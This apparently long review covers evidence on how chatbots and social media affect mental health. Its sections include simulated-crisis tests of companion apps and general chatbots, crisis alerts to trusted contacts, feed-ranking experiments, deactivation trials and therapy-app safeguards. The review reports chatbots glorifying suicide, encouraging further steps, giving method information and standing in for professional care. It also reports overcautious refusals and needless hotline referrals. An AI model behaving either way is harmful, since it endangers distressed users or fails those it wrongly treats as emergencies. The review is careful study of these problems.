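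Comparisons with experts' judgements from 2025 show a similar weakness. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites studies in which chatbots reliably refused explicit requests for suicide methods but responded inconsistently to ambiguous distress. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. An update to GPT-5 raised the share of suicide-related replies that met the company's standards from 77% to 91%.

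OpenAI also said that the updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. A later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored only 81.6% in the self-harm test with adaptive simulated users, so the 95% figure may be due in large part to an easier test. OpenAI has since replaced all these models as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains in conversations where no single message reveals the danger.

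### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots in the same crisis

The companies' own tests leave out most companion apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports how companion apps and other chatbots responded to the same simulated crises. The team, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, divided a suicidal crisis into five stages: no signs, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. They tested only suicidal thoughts and planning, because the response a person needs changes most between those two stages.

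A language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, all in Singaporean settings. At each stage, each person had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots (Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots), making 960 conversations in total. For every turn, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated how much danger the user was in and whether the chatbot recognised it, then flagged any of nine harmful and seven protective kinds of behaviour. One reply could receive several flags.

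| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average harmful flags, suicidal thoughts | Average harmful flags, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
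| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 2 | 2 |

Grok performed similarly to the companion apps, so the type of product explains only part of the difference. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude were flagged for harmful responses at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

The companion apps and Grok behaved worse once the user had a plan. On the companion apps, the behaviour that increased most was standing in for professional care, from 2.0 flags per conversation to 5.8. The most dangerous behaviours were glorifying suicide, encouraging further steps and giving information about methods. The paper's detailed figures for these three add up to a rise from about 0.5 flags per conversation to 4.6, although its text gives a smaller increase of 3.63. At least one of the three appeared in 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps.

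The companion apps often responded without judgment but were still unsafe. They referred users to crisis help in only 5% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 18% of those about planning suicide, compared with 83% and 97% for the general-purpose chatbots. In one conversation on Character.AI, a content filter stepped in only at the eighteenth turn, and the harmful exchange resumed on the next.

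The chatbots also seemed to recognise danger less often at the planning stage. The share of conversations in which the Character.AI characters fully recognised it fell from 62–88% to 17–28%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because a chatbot that missed a single message about planning or action could not be scored as fully recognising the danger in that conversation. This rule rarely matters when users express only suicidal thoughts. Claude's recognition also fell, from 100% to 77%, though its replies remained among the safest. Liao and colleagues call the harm from companion apps "crisis-agnostic" because how safely an app behaved did not depend on whether it recognised the crisis. Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, fully recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations, but that did not guarantee safe replies either.

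The exact flag counts may be unreliable because six experts checked the definitions of the harmful behaviours but not the labels GPT-5.4 assigned as judge. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of standing in for professional care, the behaviour that increased most, and the researchers revised the rubric afterwards. The researchers also acknowledge that the judge may react more strongly when a crisis is more explicit. That could explain some of the worsening on companion apps, but not why GPT-5.5 and Gemini improved under the same judge.

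Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for under-18s, so the results for the two simulated teenagers best describe a teenager who gets past the age checks.

### Missed danger and false alarms

Making a chatbot more sensitive to signs of suicide risk means it misses fewer people in danger but more often treats ordinary sadness as an emergency. Anthropic says it would rather offer support when it isn't needed than miss someone who could use it. That preference makes sense for a banner that the user can close in a second, but less sense for a message to the user's mother.

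The right level of caution therefore depends on what happens next. If p is the chance that a user is in danger, F is the cost of a false alarm, and M is the harm that acting would prevent, then acting is worthwhile when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a helpful banner prevents 999 times as much harm as an unnecessary one causes, the company should show it whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.1%. If an alert to a parent prevents only nine times as much harm as a false one causes, the threshold is 10%. Nobody knows the true amounts of harm, but because the threshold depends on their ratio, one classifier setting can't suit every step. A banner that people ignore is also harder to justify, because only the harm it would actually prevent counts in its favor.

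Companies already measure some false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. This rate leaves out overreactions that aren't refusals. A chatbot may give a grieving man a hotline number each time he mentions his wife, or treat a bad day at school as a crisis, and users may see unwanted banners.

Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude by posing as teenagers aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered crisis resources after signs of self-harm and maintained this response when testers pushed back. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it often misjudges when to inform, when to listen and when to refer users to someone who can help. A test that contains only obvious emergencies would miss these misjudgments.

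### Can an abrupt refusal do harm?

Ni and Yang argue that a chatbot can hurt a distressed person by suddenly ending an emotional conversation. The user has confided something painful and come to feel safe, then gets a stock message and a phone number. In their view, this can feel like rejection, deepen the user's shame and discourage them from asking anyone for help again. In psychotherapy, ending treatment without warning or a referral counts as abandonment, and Ni and Yang think a chatbot can have a similar effect on someone who has bonded with it.

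The evidence beyond this analogy consists mostly of users' accounts. Ni and Yang quote an anonymous post about a safety warning that interrupted an apparently empathetic conversation and left the user distressed and isolated. They also cite users who called refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling". In a survey by Chandra and colleagues, one participant described seeking help with alcohol at night and receiving only a suicide hotline number. These accounts are strong evidence that refusals upset some people, but none of them compares abrupt refusals with gentler ones, or shows that an abrupt refusal makes someone less likely to seek help or more likely to attempt suicide. Ni and Yang call their paper a conceptual framework rather than a report of accumulated evidence.

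Under one proposal, a chatbot would not give out dangerous information. It would explain its limits early, slow the conversation down instead of stopping it, acknowledge the person's feelings, and then explain in plain words which rule applies. It would also offer at least two options, such as a breathing exercise or help with a message to a friend, and make clear that the limit is not the user's fault.

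Most of the proposal seems sensible, and ChatGPT's instructions to refuse details while remaining supportive already resemble it. But it has about ten steps, which is too many for someone in immediate danger. One of its sample closing lines invites the user to come back and keep building on what works, which could encourage dependence. The companion apps in the Singaporean tests also show that a chatbot can be warm and still give very dangerous replies.

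Researchers could test the argument for secondary harm by randomly varying how a chatbot declines, while keeping the refusal and the crisis information the same. They could measure users' distress a few minutes later, whether they opened the helpline link, and whether they had spoken to anyone by the next day. If the gentler version only made people like the chatbot more, the argument would be weak.

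### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in 2025 and a similar option for adults, Trusted Contact, in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the adult version works:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
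3. Specially trained reviewers examine the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message which says that self-harm came up and encourages them to check in. It contains no details of the chat.

Human reviewers also check alerts to parents. These alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, but parents get none if the accounts aren't linked. Claude's help pages describe no similar alert, though Anthropic has procedures for assessing concerns that users or other people report.

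The potential benefit is large because a friend can visit the person, which a chatbot can't do. But OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many alerts the system sends, how many are right, or how many people get help as a result. The system also can't help people who have nobody to nominate, who may be the most isolated. An hour can be too long in an emergency, and the contact may be asleep.

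Human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes staff time. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a trusted contact and reviewers spent ten minutes on each case, they would need 2,000 hours a week, or about 50 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its team as small. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that the company also accepts that parents will sometimes get false alarms.

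The alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents may also fail to arrive. In *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, Nelson (2026) describes trying repeatedly to trigger one from a linked teenage account, without success. This evidence is weak because it comes from one tester writing for a company that sells parental monitoring software, and reviewers may have recognised the messages as a test. Still, it is a reason for parents not to treat the absence of an alert as proof that their child is well.

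The most serious objection to alert systems is that people may stop confiding in chatbots. The experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues suggested that people are less afraid to confide in a computer than in a person, and an alert may involve another person. A man who learns that his sister may get a message could delete her as his contact, or tell ChatGPT that he was joking. If a 15-year-old's distress is about her father, alerting him could also make home less safe for her.

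Much of this objection doesn't apply to Trusted Contact, because adults choose the person in advance, know that an alert is possible and can withdraw at any time. The case for alerting parents is less clear. A parent has more responsibility for a 13-year-old than a friend has for an adult, but the teenager has less say over who finds out. Letting teenagers nominate another adult they trust, such as an aunt, would help those who can't confide in a parent. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, with parental oversight. The company could test whether alerts silence people by inviting a randomly chosen group of adults to set up a contact earlier than others, then comparing how often each group later mentions suicidal thoughts and gets help from another person.

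## How social media feeds and contacts affect users' wellbeing

Unlike chatbots, social media mostly shows people what others have posted, and it may harm their wellbeing in four ways. A feed may show them more upsetting posts than they would choose to see. Seeing other people's lives may make their own seem worse. Classmates may bully them, or strangers may make sexual approaches. Time on an app may replace sleep or time with other people. Studies of screen time usually combine all four, which is one reason their results are hard to interpret.

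### How ranking changes what people see

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicted engagement, using ten kinds of response that included replies and pauses of at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. This kind of ranking treats attention as a sign that people want more of the same, although people also stop to look at upsetting things they don't want more of.

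Milli and colleagues tested whether users wanted to see the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the algorithm had picked for each person, along with the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read the posts from both sets in random order and answered questions about each one.

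The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked posts also made readers slightly sadder, more anxious and happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured emotional posts in general. People liked the ranked posts slightly more overall but wanted the political ones less. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore seems better at holding attention than at showing people the political posts they want.

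The researchers then reordered each person's feed by what that person said they wanted. The new feed contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because it dropped posts by readers' political opponents and attacks on readers' own side. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to reorder, so a platform with thousands to choose from might do better.

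Participants reported their feelings straight after each post, so the audit measured passing distress and not emotional harm. To find out whether a different feed has a longer-lasting effect on how people feel, researchers have to alter the feed.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues described the best-known attempt to test how feeds affect users' emotions in a 2014 paper. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect.

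Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions can spread through a feed without people meeting. The effect was tiny, and the study measured what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt. For example, someone whose friends have stopped posting good news may hold back their own out of tact.

Facebook had not asked the users to consent to the experiment. The paper described their acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent, but that policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Kramer's co-authors had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether users had been able to consent or opt out.

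Defenders of the experiment replied that Facebook constantly changes its ranking without asking anyone, and that outsiders can at least learn something from a published experiment. That is a fair complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't justify trying to lower the mood of people who might already be depressed. Facebook could have asked for volunteers, although the sample would have been less typical because few people accept such invitations.

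### Trials of less hostile feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative feed rankings with 9,386 American adult volunteers. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. A control group kept the ordinary ranking, while the others each got one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage.

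On average, the new feeds reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

This counts against the idea that hostile posts are a major cause of lasting unhappiness, but the test was weak. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. Four of the five alternatives were designed to reduce political hostility, so they would have done little about posts on dieting or self-harm. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that put posts back in chronological order, mainly examined political attitudes. There is therefore much better evidence that ranking makes people angry in the moment than that it damages their mental health.

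### Comparison with other people

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages, before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used these staggered dates as a natural experiment. They combined the dates for 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national student health survey. In its simplest form, the method compares two changes over the same period:

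effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change at colleges still without it)

Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%.

Comparison with other students seems a likely reason. The effect was larger for students who might feel they were missing out because they lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time.

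The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that early Facebook had profiles and friends but no feed of posts. Engagement-based ranking therefore can't explain the effect that Braghieri and colleagues found, which strengthens the case for social comparison as the cause. The lack of a feed also makes their study a poor guide to TikTok. Their method assumes that the colleges would have had similar mental health trends without Facebook, and Harvard is not a typical college. They allowed for steady differences in trend between early and late adopters, but could not rule out sudden differences.

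### Bullying, sexual approaches and violence

Social media's role in causing harm is clearer when the harm comes from contact with other people than when it comes from a feed. If a stranger sends a 14-year-old a sexual message on Instagram, the stranger reached the child through Instagram. It is less clear how often such contact happens and how often it causes lasting harm.

*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites a survey that Arturo Béjar led at Instagram and later made public as a whistleblower. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on the app in the past week, and 28% reported witnessing bullying. The paper also cites Snapchat's internal count of about 10,000 monthly reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of the victim.

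Haidt and Rausch apply the survey's 13% figure to the 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use social media, and estimate that 5.7 million receive unwanted advances each week. But 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million, and the survey covered only Instagram users aged 13 to 15. By their own population figure, the United States has about 13 million people of that age. Even if all of them used Instagram, 13% would be about 1.7 million. That is still a large number of children, though some will have blocked the sender and forgotten about it.

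Teenagers' exposure to violence on social media seems to be falling in England and Wales. Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability* (2026), a survey of nearly 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 61% had seen violent content on social media, down from 70% a year earlier. About half had seen fights involving children. Teenagers involved in violence also help produce this content, so some of them may see a conflict in their feed that they will face again at school.

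Some contacts on social apps are now chatbots. Snapchat added one called My AI in 2023, and Meta has put an assistant and AI characters into Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Teenagers can therefore come across a companion chatbot without looking for one. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed those passages. The guidelines do not show how often such conversations took place.

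It is hard to say whether a chatbot is better or worse for someone than a social media feed. In the experiments that De Freitas reviewed, a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, but participants watched assigned videos rather than scrolling through a feed.

### What happens when people leave Facebook or Instagram

Trials that pay people to deactivate their accounts measure the combined effect of all four routes. In a trial before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook improved wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, run with Meta before the 2020 election, with 19,857 participants on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram.

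The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Everyone knew they were in a study about quitting, so expectations alone were less likely to produce a difference between the groups. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

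Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to the 52.4th. On the question about happiness, it is equivalent to about one person in 19 answering "often" instead of "sometimes".

Allcott and colleagues compare these gains with those from psychological treatments and exercises, which average 0.27 SD. The gain from leaving Facebook was about 22% of that average and the gain from leaving Instagram about 15%, although one sentence in the paper swaps the two figures. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

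Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the trial, and nobody under 18 took part. Several authors worked for Meta, but under the agreement the company could not block publication. The trial compared six weeks away with one week, so it can't show the effects of a year away. It also can't show what would happen if a user's friends left too.

### Telling people to use social media less

Smaller trials often find larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found an average improvement in depression of 0.25 SD (95% CI 0.10 to 0.41), about four times the effect of leaving Facebook in the large trial. The difference may be partly because the trials measured different things, but people in small studies may also report feeling better because they know they are expected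 to.

In an influential 2018 experiment, students who were asked to spend no more than 10 minutes a day on each of three apps became less lonely. Recent attempts to get similar results have failed. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University, with more than 870 young adults. Telling people to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health.

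Most participants exceeded their limit. In the first three experiments, people started at nearly three hours a day and cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. The results are good evidence that this kind of advice doesn't work, but weak evidence about what would happen if people followed it. In the 2018 experiment and a similar one in 2021, students started at only about an hour a day, so a 30-minute limit required a much smaller cut.

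In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) report that young adults' symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% and symptoms of anxiety by 16.1% after a week's detox. But participants chose whether to take part in the detox, and there was no randomised comparison group. People who decide to quit during a bad week may feel better a week later even without the detox.

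### Sleep, company and trials with teenagers

Time on social media could do harm even if every post were pleasant, because it can replace sleep and time with friends. In a Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 45% of American teenagers said social media reduced how much they slept. Lost time with friends is harder to measure. In the large deactivation trial, phone tracking showed that people who left Facebook spent only about 9 minutes a day less on their phones, while those who left Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. Any benefit of leaving Instagram is therefore unlikely to have come from more time with friends in person.

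*Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a report for the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), describes the government's pilot of social media restrictions with 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. For a month, some of the teenagers spent no more than 15 minutes a day on each app, some stayed off the apps between 9pm and 7am, and some deleted them. A control group kept using social media as usual.

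Families found the curfew easiest to enforce, and it brought the most consistent reports of better sleep. Deleting the apps seemed to help concentration, but it cut teenagers off from group chats where their friends made plans. Parents compared the first days to withdrawal. Many teenagers evaded the rules by using laptops or old phones.

The pilot can't show that the restrictions caused the improvements, because the researchers relied on interviews, assigned families to groups partly by preference, and let some switch groups. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward calls the pilot a feasibility study and criticises it for having no control group. It did have one, but his main objection still applies because the researchers did not assign families at random.

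Few randomised trials have involved teenagers. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes one with 269 people aged 13 to 17, which tested whether adding a decision point when they opened an app would reduce habitual use. It focused mainly on habit rather than mental health. A British study called the IRL Trial will restrict social media for entire school classes, which should show whether giving up an app is easier, or does more good, when a teenager's friends give it up too. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) announces a study of Britain's planned age limits.

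### What the companies knew

In 2020, Meta ran a deactivation experiment called Project Mercury. According to the company's summary, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the results as "tainted" by negative media coverage. Participants who had read that Facebook was harmful might have expected to feel better without it, so the objection is reasonable, but it was a reason to run a better experiment, which Allcott and colleagues showed was possible.

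In an internal survey of 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. Facebook also estimated from users' answers that 12.5% of its users had compulsive habits that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. These figures are valuable because outsiders could not have collected them, but they measure only what users believe caused their problems.

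The public has seen only part of social media companies' internal research. Whistleblowers chose some of the documents, and lawyers suing the companies chose others. Haidt and Rausch, who describe their essay as the case for the prosecution, then selected the passages they found most revealing. One of these is a chat in which Meta researchers called Instagram a drug and themselves "basically pushers". The chat shows that some staff were worried, but it is not evidence of how Instagram affects users. Meta holds the full record of its research and could publish it, including any studies that found benefits.

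Court testimony has similar limits, because each side's lawyers choose the questions. In August 2026, American states took Meta to trial over claims that it had addicted teenagers. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified the day before Meta settled (NBC News' *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction suit with states* (2026)), but the settlement came before Mark Zuckerberg could testify (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). In October, during another trial, Meta settled with a teenager who blamed Instagram and Facebook for her mental health problems (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)). Because both cases settled, neither jury decided whether the platforms had caused the harm.

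### Did social media cause the rise in teenage distress?

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that social media was a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety in the 2010s. Symptoms rose in many Western countries soon after smartphones became common, especially among girls. In a British study of 10,904 children aged 14, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour.

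In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski made the best-known case that the effects are small. Using surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers, they found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch reply that this average mixes girls with boys and social media with television. This is a strong reply, because a broad average could easily hide harm to girls. In a widely cited review, the correlation between social media use and overall wellbeing was close to zero, but it was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Even these correlations explain only about 2% to 3% of the variation in depression and anxiety.

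A correlation between social media use and poor mental health can't show which came first. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, argues that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Studies that follow teenagers over time have had mixed results. In a Melbourne cohort of nearly 1,200 people, those who used social media for two or more hours a day had a higher risk of depressive symptoms a year later, particularly girls aged 12 and 13 (Neuroscience News' *Two Hours of Daily Social Media Linked to Teen Depression*). But a University of Manchester study of about 25,000 pupils found no sign that heavier use led to more symptoms the following year.

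Researchers disagree partly about which factors to adjust for. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, says that the link between social media use and mental health is basically zero after adjusting for personality, family and school. A difficult home, for example, could lead to both more scrolling and depression, so without adjustment the two could be linked even if scrolling did no harm. But if social media makes a girl more anxious or turns her classmates against her, adjusting for anxiety or school life removes some of that harm from the estimate.

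Haidt and Rausch's best reply is that studies of individuals miss the effects of a whole generation moving online. A teenager who quits social media alone still has friends who are on their phones, and may lose touch with them. In a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month. But they were willing to pay to have most students at their college, including themselves, give it up.

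This argument could explain why trials find small effects, but it isn't evidence that the group effect is large. Trials with whole classes can test part of the argument, but they can't isolate the effect of social media in the 2010s, because other things changed then as well.

Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* suggests that the two sides are arguing about different questions, one being whether social media is safe for teenagers and the other whether it has measurably changed their average mental health. The figures on sexual approaches are reason enough to doubt that the platforms are safe for young teenagers. The case that social media was a major cause of the rise in depression is much weaker, because it relies on timing, disputed correlations and trials mostly with adults.

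### What a small average can hide

A small change in the average can matter a great deal to people near the threshold for illness. Haidt and Rausch illustrate this with a wellbeing scale that has a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone improves by the same amount, the share below 41 falls as follows:

| Improvement for everyone | Share scoring below 41 |
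|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| 0.06 SD, as in the large Facebook trial | 6.8% |
| 0.22 SD, the figure Haidt and Rausch use | 5.0% |

Haidt and Rausch conclude that two weeks of reduced social media use could cut clinical depression among young adults by about a third. Based on the smaller effect found in the Facebook trial, the reduction would be about a ninth. Both estimates assume that everyone benefits equally, which is unlikely.

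As with chatbots, the harm could instead fall on a few users. The average would also be 0.06 SD if Facebook made only 6% of users worse off, each by a full standard deviation. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* describes a study in which the link between social media and mental health varied between teenagers and between platforms. The study could not establish cause, because teenagers may message their friends more on days when they already feel close to them.

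Researchers could look for a badly affected minority in large trials by comparing the spread of scores as well as the averages. If Facebook made 6% of otherwise typical users worse off by a full standard deviation, scores would vary about 3% more among people who kept using it than among people who left. A trial with nearly 18,000 people, like the one on Facebook, is probably just large enough to detect that. Allcott and colleagues found no clear difference between heavier and lighter users, or between people who had started out happier and less happy. If Facebook does serious harm to a small group of adults, their hours of use or initial mood may not be enough to identify them.

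## Safeguards and outcomes in digital mental health services

A mental health service that treats people through an app can choose whom to admit, limit what its chatbot discusses and have staff ready to step in if a patient gets worse. Companies that run social feeds or general-purpose chatbots do much less of this, because they accept almost anyone for almost any purpose. Most therapy chatbots use methods from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

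### A patient's route through a guarded service

Suppose a woman with mild depression signs up for a therapy app with a chatbot. She first reads that it offers exercises for low mood, can't diagnose her and doesn't replace a therapist. A narrow purpose like this makes the chatbot easier to test, because the company can list topics the chatbot should never discuss, such as medication doses.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot by Spring Health, the company behind the VERA-MH test. Of the 3,406 people who completed the screening, 184 were eligible and 125 took part. The pilot excluded anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the past two weeks, had a serious mental illness or was already in psychotherapy. Such exclusions protect people from an unproven product but leave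 researchers with little evidence about those at greatest risk.

Once the woman starts chatting, software limits what the language model receives and what it can send back. The best-documented example is a generative version of Woebot, a therapy chatbot that otherwise used scripted replies. In a 2023 trial that Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, each message went through several checks:

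1. A classifier looked for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of this kind. If it found one, the message never reached the language model, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier caught off-topic messages and steered the user back to the exercise.
3. The remaining messages went to the model with a short set of rules, such as not to diagnose or give medical advice.
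4. Filters and a list of banned words checked the reply before the user saw it.

Which messages the first check catches depends heavily on how it is defined. A user who writes "everyone would be better off without me" has not stated a clear intention, so the check might miss her message.

In Spring Health's pilot, a classifier screened conversations for risk as they happened and alerted clinicians, who reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours and decided whether to phone the person. Ten of the 125 participants (8%) triggered an alert: five for possible harm to themselves, two for harm to others and three for harm from others. None of them needed a call. The self-harm alerts came from people who mentioned death in another context, such as a panic attack, or who felt like a burden.

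The pilot shows that a small service can review alerts quickly. It can't show whether the classifier finds people who are suicidal, because the screening had excluded them and the clinicians found none among the alerts. It mostly measured the number of false alarms, which Spring Health had accepted by making the classifier very sensitive.

Escalation can mean a call from a clinician, a message to the patient's therapist or a referral to emergency services. Some apps rely on the patient to act. Clare R, a German therapy chatbot, directs people in crisis to other services and blocks them from using the app, which may amount to an abrupt refusal if nobody follows up.

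Digital mental health services should log adverse events, meaning any unwanted health occurrences during treatment, whatever their cause. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that did this with a weekly question about any new physical or mental health problem, which would include a sprained ankle. Researchers can later compare how often events occurred with and without the chatbot, so nobody has to guess the cause of each one.

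### How often developers report each safeguard

Few studies describe the whole route. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots from 11 countries. The table shows how many of these studies reported each safeguard. It uses the review's totals where available and otherwise counts the studies that the review names or cites.

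| Safeguard | Studies (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Extra training of the model on selected material | 12 |
| Written instructions to the model | 9 |
| Some human oversight during use | 7 |
| Statement that the chatbot does not replace professional care | 7 |
| Exclusion of people with suicidal thoughts | 5 |
| Retrieval of vetted material for replies | 4 |
| Formal monitoring of adverse events | 2 |
| Definition of an adverse event | 0 |

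Developers put most of their effort into the model and much less into what happens to patients afterwards. The count of seven studies with human oversight is generous, since it includes one in which researchers only stayed in contact with participants. Some of the 21 studies tested prototypes in a single session, so they had less need for a crisis team. Commercial services may also have unpublished safeguards.

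Extra training did not always use suitable data. The developers of one Kenyan chatbot used public conversation data that nobody had adapted to local students, and added artificial examples. Written instructions can also fail. HopeBot, a depression screening chatbot that relied on them, gave generic reassurance to simulated users who expressed suicidal thoughts, instead of directing them to emergency care.

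Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that systems with several layers of protection consistently did better than simpler ones. This may well be true, but their evidence is weak. None of the studies randomly assigned people to more or fewer safeguards. Also, a service that doesn't look for harm will report little of it. Therabot, which had the strictest human supervision in the review, also has one of the longest lists of recorded problems.

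### Trials of therapy chatbots

| Chatbot | People and length | Comparison | Benefit | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults, 4 weeks plus 4 weeks of follow-up | Waiting list | Symptoms fell more than on the waiting list | 15 staff interventions over safety, 13 to correct replies |
| Woebot, generative version | 160 adults, 2 weeks | Scripted Woebot | Similar satisfaction; symptoms not an outcome | No serious events, 4 undesirable replies |
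| Limbic Care | 531 adults, 6 weeks | Digital workbook | More use, no advantage in symptoms | Similar share with adverse events, none serious |
| Spring Health's pilot | 125 adults, 2 weeks | None | Symptoms fell slightly | 10 alerts, none needing outreach |

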